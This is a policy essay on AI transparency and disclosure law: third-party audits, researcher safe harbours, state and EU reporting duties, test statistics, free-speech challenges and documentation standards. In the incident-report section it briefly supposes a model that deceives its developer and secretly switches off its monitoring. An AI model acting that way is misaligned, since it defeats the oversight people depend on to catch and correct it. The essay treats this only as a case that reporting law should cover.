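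The public wording was probably not false, which makes the problem harder to catch with a law against misleading statements. The uncertainty mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of danger from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed that threshold already. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

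An assessor who sees both versions can notice this kind of difference. Evidence that a company never put in the report is harder to judge. METR (2026) had concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. The report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it drew heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. The Illinois rule on justifying redactions would not help here, because it applies to text that a developer removes from a document, not to facts that were never in it.

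### What a law would have to guarantee

METR's voluntary access went further in some ways than the Illinois act would. A compliance auditor could not normally demand forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic might have been less open with an inspector it could not send away. Anthropic has since announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team broader access, like an employee's. The team's six members work in the company's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions.

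But the company controlled the limits of the original assessment. It could decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An assessor in that position might hold back criticism even if nobody threatened it.

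A statute could set the scope of an assessment in advance, give the assessor a right to interviews and tests, and let a regulator or judge settle disputes quickly. It could also bar developers from ending an assessment because they dislike the questions. The Illinois act does little of this, and its exception for trade secrets would probably have allowed most of the same redactions. The most useful addition would be a right for officials to read the full report, as the New York bill and the verification part of the FRONTIER Act propose. The assessor should also be free to state publicly which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, as METR did.

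*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. If she is right, confidential access for officials and auditors is not enough, and a law should also make developers publish as much of the underlying evidence as they safely can.

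### Researchers whom nobody invited

Many useful tests come from academics, journalists and hobbyists who have no contract with a developer. They can usually test only the public product, and its terms of service may forbid getting around safeguards or extracting information about the model. A researcher who shows that a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon may have broken those terms. The company can close the account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

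*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules on disclosing flaws responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and independent reviewers would help decide who qualified. The second promise matters because a company can stop most projects by closing an account, without going to court. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. The main difficulty is telling a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one, since both may type the same prompts.

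American researchers have gained little legal protection since. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from a copyright law against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their platforms, not from that law. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime statute for good-faith security research, but this does not stop companies from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for targeted safe harbours for researchers who follow good practice. The Illinois act will let members of the public report a critical safety incident, but it does not protect them from the developer if they discovered the incident by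 breaking the developer's terms.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and make their results free to the public. The rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. If a platform believes a request would put its security or trade secrets at risk, it can ask the regulator to change the request, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides.

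The act separately requires these platforms to give qualified researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing that access. A researcher could use these rights to study how a large platform's algorithm spreads election lies. They would not help someone test a frontier model for weapons knowledge if its developer offered it only through a service outside the act's rules for the largest platforms.

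## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A disclosure is useful only if it helps someone make a decision. Current laws require some disclosure to the public, business customers, affected people and regulators, but some of these groups get much more information than others.

| Reader | Decision | Main disclosures the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether to use a model, criticise its developer or ask for stricter laws | Transparency reports, safety frameworks, training-data summaries |
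| Business customers | Whether a model or system suits the job, and how to use it safely | EU documentation for firms that build on a model; instructions for high-risk systems |
| Affected people | Whether to challenge a decision | Notices and explanations |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate or step in | EU technical documentation, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports |

### The transparency report

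California, New York and Illinois require the same basic transparency report by the day a developer releases a frontier model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has seven items:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
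- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A developer with $400 million in revenue could comply in a few lines, most of which would already be on its sales page. It might write that the model was released on 1 March, produces text in English and Spanish, is for general assistance and is closed to children under 13.

A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card. But none of the three laws specifies how much detail a summary needs. A developer could write, "We tested the model for biological risk, with some help from an outside laboratory, and it stayed below our threshold," and argue that it had complied. Ziosi and her co-writers describe California's approach as trusting companies to disclose their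 evidence while government bodies verify it, but a summary like this would give officials very little to verify.

New York can require companies to publish more without passing a new law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's AI office do this if it would help safety and transparency. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to compare but no more detailed.

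### What makes a test result informative

Suppose the developer reports that its model gave no dangerous answers in 300 trials. If the trials were independent and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate that still fits this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

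A model that passes all 300 trials of a test could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. If users sent it a million similar requests, that rate would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so a developer that wanted to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 such trials.

Even the number of trials can mislead. If the testers used 30 prompts ten times each, and the model nearly always treats the same prompt in the same way, they have something closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The limit then rises to almost 10%. A determined user can also keep trying. With a 1% chance on each independent attempt, someone who made 100 attempts would get at least one dangerous answer with probability

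1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Uncertainty in a test score matters most when the score is near a threshold. Suppose the model correctly answers 112 of 200 weapons questions, or 56%, and the developer's threshold for extra safeguards is 60%. The 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the model's true rate on questions of this kind could be as high as 63%, which is above the threshold. A reader told only that the model was "below the threshold" could not tell this result from a score of 5%.

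The score also depends on which version of the model the testers used. In April 2025 Meta publicised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the publicly downloadable version later ranked far lower.

The tools a model is given can affect its score even more. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software problems with early supporting tools and 28.3% with better ones. A developer that tests for a dangerous ability with poor tools will get a reassuringly low score, which will no longer hold once someone builds better tools.

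A useful report on a test would therefore include:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the prompts, or a sample of them if publishing them all would be dangerous;
- the tools the model could use and how many attempts it had at each question;
- how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability, including any extra training;
- the number of independent trials and the margin of error;
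- how human experts and novices did on the same questions.

The state laws do not specifically require any of these. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to give the AI Office much more, including sample answers, but the public sees only summaries.

### What business customers receive

A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's general-purpose model needs to know what the model can and cannot do. The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that the model's provider must supply. The list covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, licence, architecture and number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. The provider must also explain how to connect the model to other software, and describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected that data.

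This list does not include test results. The Act separately requires the documentation to give customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a provider that knew its model misread job applications in Polish would take a legal risk by not telling them. But a customer who wanted the error rate might have to negotiate for it.

The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that free, open-source models are exempt from this duty. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. It presumably exists because anyone can download and test an open model. Testing can measure the model's errors, but the weights do not reveal what data the provider trained it on.

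From 2 December 2027, the hiring vendor will also have to give employers instructions for using its tool. These must cover the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the vendor measured it, the circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how people should oversee it. "When appropriate", they must also describe how well the tool works for particular groups. An employer who learns from the instructions that the tool ranks women five places lower than equally qualified men could choose another product or check the rankings by hand. The vendor could argue that describing performance by group is not appropriate, but that would be hard to defend for a hiring tool.

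The US frontier laws do much less for business customers. An employer in Chicago would get the same public report as everyone else.

### Training data

People want to know about training data for different reasons. A photographer may want to know whether a company used her pictures, while an employer may want to know whether a hiring model was trained on data from enough older applicants. The EU and California both require public summaries of training data, which are more useful to the photographer than to the employer.

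In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. The European Commission's July 2025 template requires providers to name their main public datasets and list the web domains from which they collected the most content. Larger companies must list the top 10% of domains. If the photographer finds her website on the list, she has reason to ask more questions but no proof that her photos were used, because the provider may have taken only the text.

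California's AB 2013 has applied to generative AI since January 2026. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), it has no size threshold, so a start-up has the same duty as OpenAI. It covers systems released since 2022, including free ones, and requires disclosure on 12 topics. For example, a developer must disclose the sources or owners of its datasets, how many data points they contain, whether it paid for them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. It must also disclose when it collected the data and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

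The law requires only a "high-level" summary, and OpenAI's shows how little detail such a summary can contain. The company groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data, and reports that it began collecting around 2018. A customer could not use the summary to choose between two OpenAI models, and the photographer would learn only that OpenAI uses public material, which she probably already knew.

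Congress may go further. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a bipartisan House bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would set disclosure rules on training data for the most important models. The bill would also cover how developers train these models and whether they collect users' data.

### Notices to affected people

The EU Act will require employers that use a high-risk hiring tool to tell job applicants about its use. If a decision based on the tool significantly harms someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Colorado's new law will require something similar.

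These rights are more useful when the explanation is specific. An applicant told only that software ranked her 41st has nothing to dispute. If the employer writes that the software gave her no credit for her last job because it could not find an end date, she can correct the mistake.

Nobody can send this kind of notice to the people at risk from a frontier model, because nobody knows in advance who they are. For catastrophic risk, the public and regulators have to act on their behalf.

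### What regulators can see

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what providers of general-purpose models must include in the technical documentation they keep for regulators, which is much more detailed than what customers get. Providers must explain their main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what they designed the model to optimise, and how they looked for unsuitable or biased data. They must also record the computing power and time used for training, and the model's actual or estimated energy consumption.

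For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also include evaluation results, the criteria and metrics behind them, and a detailed account of any attempts to make the model misbehave. An official could use this to work out whether "below the threshold" meant 56% or 5%. But the provider normally shares the documentation only when a regulator asks, so its value depends on the regulator having enough experts to request the right files and understand them.

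The European Union's 2026 amendment sets out how other public bodies can use the files on high-risk systems. A national equality body, for example, can request a hiring vendor's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the vendor if necessary. An applicant who suspects discrimination cannot read the file herself, but she can complain to the equality body.

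In New York and Illinois, large frontier developers must also tell the state who owns them. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, and a publicly traded company must name everyone with at least 50%. Each developer must also name three people whom officials can contact, a modest requirement that would matter a great deal in an emergency.

### Incident reports

Tests before release cannot find everything, so regulators also need to learn quickly when something goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers:

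- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition leaves out some important warning signs. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help make a weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone was hurt or killed. By then the state would have lost its best chance to prevent the harm.

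| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
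| EU Code, models with systemic risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Suppose engineers discover at 9 a.m. on 3 March that a model has secretly switched off its monitoring, which meets the definition of a reportable incident. Once all three laws apply, the developer would have until 9 a.m. on 6 March to tell New York and Illinois, and until 18 March to tell California. A company that must report to New York within three days gains little by delaying its report to California, so companies will probably report to all three states by the shortest deadline.

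Under the state laws, a developer's report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It does not have to explain the cause or how the developer will prevent a repeat, although New York's office could require this. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, by contrast, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

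The EU's definition of a serious incident is also broader. The text that AGORA reproduces includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that unlawfully discriminates could qualify. The vendor may not know about the discrimination, because the employer uses the tool. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, an employer that cannot reach the vendor, for instance because the vendor does not answer within 24 hours, takes over the vendor's duties. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so the article will probably have little effect before then.

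For models with systemic risk, the five-day deadline covers theft of weights even if nobody gets hurt. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting in stages is better than a single short statement because a company rarely understands an incident on the day it has to report it.

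The American states exempt individual reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the public will not see them. Officials will publish anonymous, combined information once a year, beginning in California on 1 January 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose when the law demands little. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. The indicators cover how the company built its model, what the model can do, what risks it poses and how people use it. The researchers invite companies to submit information, and if a company doesn't, they search public sources.

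The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies, which averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing, and about how people used their models after release.

The drop in the average probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, most of which scored poorly. Meta's fall is harder to attribute to these changes, although the new indicators affected its score too.

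IBM's score matters more than the average because it shows that a company can satisfy almost all of the indicators and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask for this information before they buy. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have no incentive to lead. This fits poorly with the economic argument for disclosure, because customers did not treat withholding information as a bad enough sign to force the better companies to disclose it.

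The index measures only openness, so a company that describes a dangerous model in detail could outscore one that keeps its excellent safeguards secret.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Developers' best reason for withholding information is that rivals would use it. xAI argues that competitors could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. Both could be right, because the harm depends on the level of detail. A competitor would learn very little from "licensed news archives", but could save months of experiments by knowing the name of an obscure archive and its share of the training data.

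The trade-secret objection is much weaker for test conditions. A rival gains almost nothing from knowing that the developer ran 300 trials with the safeguards off, so trade secrecy usually doesn't justify leaving such details out of a report.

Disclosing some details would help criminals rather than competitors. If a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a virus, the developer should publish that such prompts exist and how often they work, but not the prompt itself. Test questions also need some secrecy because developers could train on them. A regulator could keep the full set confidential while the public sees a few harmless examples.

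The EU sorts readers roughly this way, and its officials must protect confidential information. The American states rely more on redaction, which normally hides the same text from both officials and the public.

### Free speech

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that courts use in these challenges, and the choice of test often decides the case.

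| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Usual test for laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

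In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Elon Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required platforms to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. A trial judge applied the lenient *Zauderer* test and let the law stand. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting rules. It thought the state was making companies address politically charged subjects, not just describe their products. But it suggested a law could require platforms to publish the moderation policies they already had.

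The same court blocked a rule requiring online services to assess, in reports to the state, how their products might expose children to harmful content, because the rule made businesses give opinions on what was harmful. The reports were confidential, so a state cannot assume that keeping a disclosure from the public avoids First Amendment problems.

Scientific disagreement can also make a required statement "controversial". The Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but courts have since struck down warnings about cancer risks from two chemicals, acrylamide and glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists disagree at least as much about catastrophic risks from AI.

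xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the first big test of these ideas for AI. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relies on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments as well as the First. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought that training-data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning eventually.

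The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary protection from the law, but its reasoning could affect every AI disclosure law in the western states.

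California has support from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even though the Institute usually defends speakers against the government. Its July brief on the public's need for more transparency, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that AI companies control information about how their systems work and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

No court has made a similar ruling on the frontier laws. The basic items these laws require developers to disclose, such as a model's release date and languages, are plainly factual. Summaries of catastrophic risk are easier to challenge because they involve judgement on a disputed subject. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and does not have to adopt the state's opinion, so its report looks more like a description of its own existing policy.

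States can reduce the legal risk by asking companies for facts, such as "the model answered 112 of 200 questions with its safeguards off," rather than for opinions on whether a model endangers society. Such facts are also more useful to readers.

### Whether anyone reads disclosures

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against mandatory disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argued that people mostly do not read required disclosures, often misunderstand those they do read, and seldom make better decisions as a result. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and offends few people, but each new document leaves readers with less attention for the others. A disclosure law can also do harm if legislators pass it instead of a rule that would have worked.

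There is good evidence that people ignore fine print. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked shoppers on the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Job applicants are likewise unlikely to read a 200-page system card.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998. Inspectors gave each restaurant an A, B or C, and many restaurants had to show the grade in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more responsive to hygiene, so clean restaurants earned more. They also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

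That last result did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed it in 2019 with better data. They found that Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Scores may also have risen partly because inspectors were reluctant to leave a restaurant one point short of an A. The grades probably changed how restaurants and customers behaved, but there is no good evidence that they made people healthier.

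Even the change in behaviour depended on conditions that don't hold for AI reports. Diners saw a single letter while choosing where to eat, could easily go to another restaurant, and were protecting their own health. An inspector awarded the grade, whereas a frontier developer writes its own transparency report, and the people at risk may never use the model. A letter grade for a whole model would also be misleading, because the model might refuse every weapons question and still be easy to turn into a hacking tool.

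Transparency reports do not need many readers. If a developer publishes a score with the exact model version and test conditions, one researcher can repeat the test to check the score. If it is wrong, a journalist can report the discrepancy, and the attorney general can investigate whether the developer misled the public. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies most strongly to notices that ordinary people must study to protect themselves, and much less to reports written for specialists, provided those reports contain enough detail to check.

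## Standard formats and public registers

Two careful reports on the same danger can be impossible to compare if each developer chooses its own measurements. In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people with tasks relevant to making a biological weapon. Experts with GPT-4 and the internet scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. In May 2025 Anthropic published a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet.

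A reader cannot tell from these figures which model gives more help. One is a difference and the other a ratio, and the two companies set different tasks. A common format would have had both companies report:

- the task and the time allowed;
- the number of participants and their expertise;
- each group's average score, with a margin of error;
- how the graders scored the answers;
- the model's version, and whether its safeguards were on.

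The reader might still decide that the experiments were too different to compare, but would know why. An empty box in a standard format is also much easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a 200-page system card. If every developer records the same items in the same units, a program can collect them from a hundred reports in seconds.

### Model cards, datasheets and labels

The loosest formats are lists of questions to answer in prose. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2018 and published the paper in 2019. Their card covers the model's details, intended use, training data, test data, performance measures, ethical concerns and other warnings. It also breaks results down by group, so a card for a hiring tool would show its errors for women and men separately. Earlier in 2018, Gebru had led a similar proposal for datasheets, which record why someone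 created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it.

The developer fills in a model card for anyone who might use the model, and can leave out whatever it likes. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis by Weixin Liang and colleagues of 32,111 documentation pages on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The analysis found that only 44.2% of models had a card, and that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. A cautious customer most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation.

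Other formats are modelled on the nutrition labels on packaged food. In 2018 Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed such a label for datasets, and in 2023 Twilio, an American communications company, introduced one for AI features. Twilio's label tells business customers, among other things, which model a feature uses, whether the supplier trains on their data and whether a person reviews the output.

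The law fixes the quantities and units on food labels, and a laboratory can check the grams of salt, but AI disclosures have no comparable unit for unfairness or for knowledge of weapons. When developers also write their own labels, errors can persist for a long time. Apple began requiring privacy labels for apps in December 2020, and the next month Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* checked about two dozen and found that more than a dozen were misleading or wrong.

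### The Model Documentation Form

The EU's form for general-purpose models is stricter because it specifies the units and precision of the information and who can receive it. The form is part of the Code of Practice's transparency chapter, which AGORA reproduces as *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. A company that signs the chapter must document everything on the form but may use a different layout. The table lists some of the items and who can receive them.

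| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Customers building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

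The AI Office would learn that a model had 3 × 10^11 parameters, while a customer would learn only that it had between 100 billion and 500 billion. This is a good way to protect a trade secret while still giving the customer some information. The line about bias is harder to defend, because a vendor that builds a hiring tool on the model has to look for bias itself and would benefit from knowing what the developer had already checked. The vendor can ask for further information it needs to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories must normally reply within 14 days.

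The form lets a developer enter "N/A" for energy use if it cannot make an estimate because a computing supplier has withheld critical data, but the developer should then explain what kind of information is missing. The developer must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale.

Officials receive only the items they request and strictly need for a particular task. The form would make it easy to compare every developer's energy use, but no office automatically holds a full set of forms.

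### The training-content template

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides this summary into general information, data sources and data processing. A provider must name and link to any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for a given type of content, such as text or images. It must also name its web crawlers, describe how they behave, and name any AI models on the market that it used to generate training data. For data licensed from rightsholders, it only has to confirm that it has such licences and tick the types of content. It does not have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

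The template has three bands for the size of training data. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and models trained on 11 trillion and 60 trillion tokens both fall in the top band.

Companies have interpreted even this simple form very differently. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills in nearly every box but does not always answer the question asked. Where the template asks for a list of web domains, OpenAI gave categories, such as patent repositories and legal resources. It also added an "Other" box to the yes-or-no question about licences and ticked it. Maynard, who compares the summaries on his website, found that Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources. A blank in Google's summary could mean "no", "unknown" or that Google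 chose not to disclose the answer. Microsoft answered some yes-or-no questions in prose.

OpenAI's dates show why a template should define its fields as well as name them. In its summary for California, the company says it began collecting data around 2018. Its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, which begins more than two years before OpenAI existed. The EU period may include pages that someone else had saved earlier. The template could have settled this with separate fields for when the pages were saved and when the provider obtained them.

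Blankvoort and colleagues scored the quality of five early summaries using 242 checks, each given a full, half or zero mark and weighted by importance. Apertus, a Swiss public project, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 did worst, with 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The comparison is a little harsh, because Microsoft had not labelled the document as its official summary and the questions in it did not match the template's. A high score does not mean that readers learn much. Bria, which trains its image model only on licensed pictures, scored well partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data.

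The threat of fines seems to have done more to prompt disclosure than the template's publication. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that the leading developers had published no summaries months after the duty began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules.

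The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries by 7 August. They averaged about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not state which edition. The summaries would therefore usually not help the photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her website. Later that month the Commission contacted developers that had not published the form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

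### Machine-readable summaries and STREAM

Illinois will require large frontier developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, for the public as well as officials. The General Assembly said the purpose is "to facilitate verification of model claims", but it did not specify a file type or list of fields, and the act does not specifically assign that decision to an agency. A developer that puts its summaries in a system card still has to make them machine-readable.

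A machine-readable file with one field called "biological risk" and the entry "below threshold" would be almost useless. A more useful file would have separate fields for the model's version, the name of the test, the number of questions (200), the number of correct answers (112), the threshold (60%) and whether the safeguards were on. A program could then calculate the score of 56%, add the margin of error of 7 percentage points, and flag this result along with every other one that could reach its threshold within the margin of error.

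Illinois left out standard tags like those used in US company accounts. In 2009 the US securities regulator began phasing in a rule that companies attach a standard tag to each figure in their accounts, so that software can find "revenue" whatever the page layout. Companies can invent their own tags when no standard one fits, but figures with invented tags are harder to compare. If each AI developer in Illinois invents all its own fields, the state will lose most of the benefit of standard tags.

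STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, would supply many of the missing fields. Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It asks a developer to report:

- which threat the test is relevant to;
- how the testers wrote and graded the questions;
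- how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities;
- how well the model did, and how certain the result is;
- how people or other models did on the same test;
- what the developer concluded from the result.

Under STREAM, which is voluntary, the developer would complete a three-page template for its public model report. The template covers the conditions that determine what a score means. Illinois could make its machine-readable rule much more useful by adopting similar fields.

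### Registers of AI systems

Standard disclosures are of little use if nobody can find them. The Commission's template calls for providers to publish summaries on their own websites and wherever they distribute the model. But the AI Accountability Lab reported that the summaries were "VERY difficult to find" and that it discovered some almost by accident. Outsiders now keep the lists of summaries, such as the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which names models that seem to lack one. A government register would put the summaries in one place and make missing ones obvious.

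The EU's AI Act sets up a public database for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, will have to enter its own name and the tool's name, purpose, basic logic and status, the countries where it is on sale, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The instructions must describe the tool's accuracy, so a rejected applicant's lawyer could look that up in the database. Entries for police, migration and border systems go in a non-public section and omit the instructions, while critical infrastructure systems go in national registers.

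Public bodies that use a listed system must also register that use, but private employers do not have to. A job applicant could therefore learn that a tool exists but not whether the company that rejected her uses it. The high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, so it is too early to judge how complete the entries will be.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, covers public bodies' tools that significantly influence decisions about people or interact directly with the public. Officials write a short summary for general readers and a longer account of who is responsible for the tool, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what could go wrong. They can leave out sensitive details, for example to protect national security.

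The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024. That November, the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since then. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, and the register has grown since. In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported that an internal review of software used to detect benefit fraud had found disparities between groups, including by age, disability and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the findings through a freedom-of-information request.

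The register's 33 records could cover most of the tools that ought to be in it or only a small fraction, because nobody has published a reliable total. The government could fix this by refusing to pay for a new tool until the department has given it a register number.

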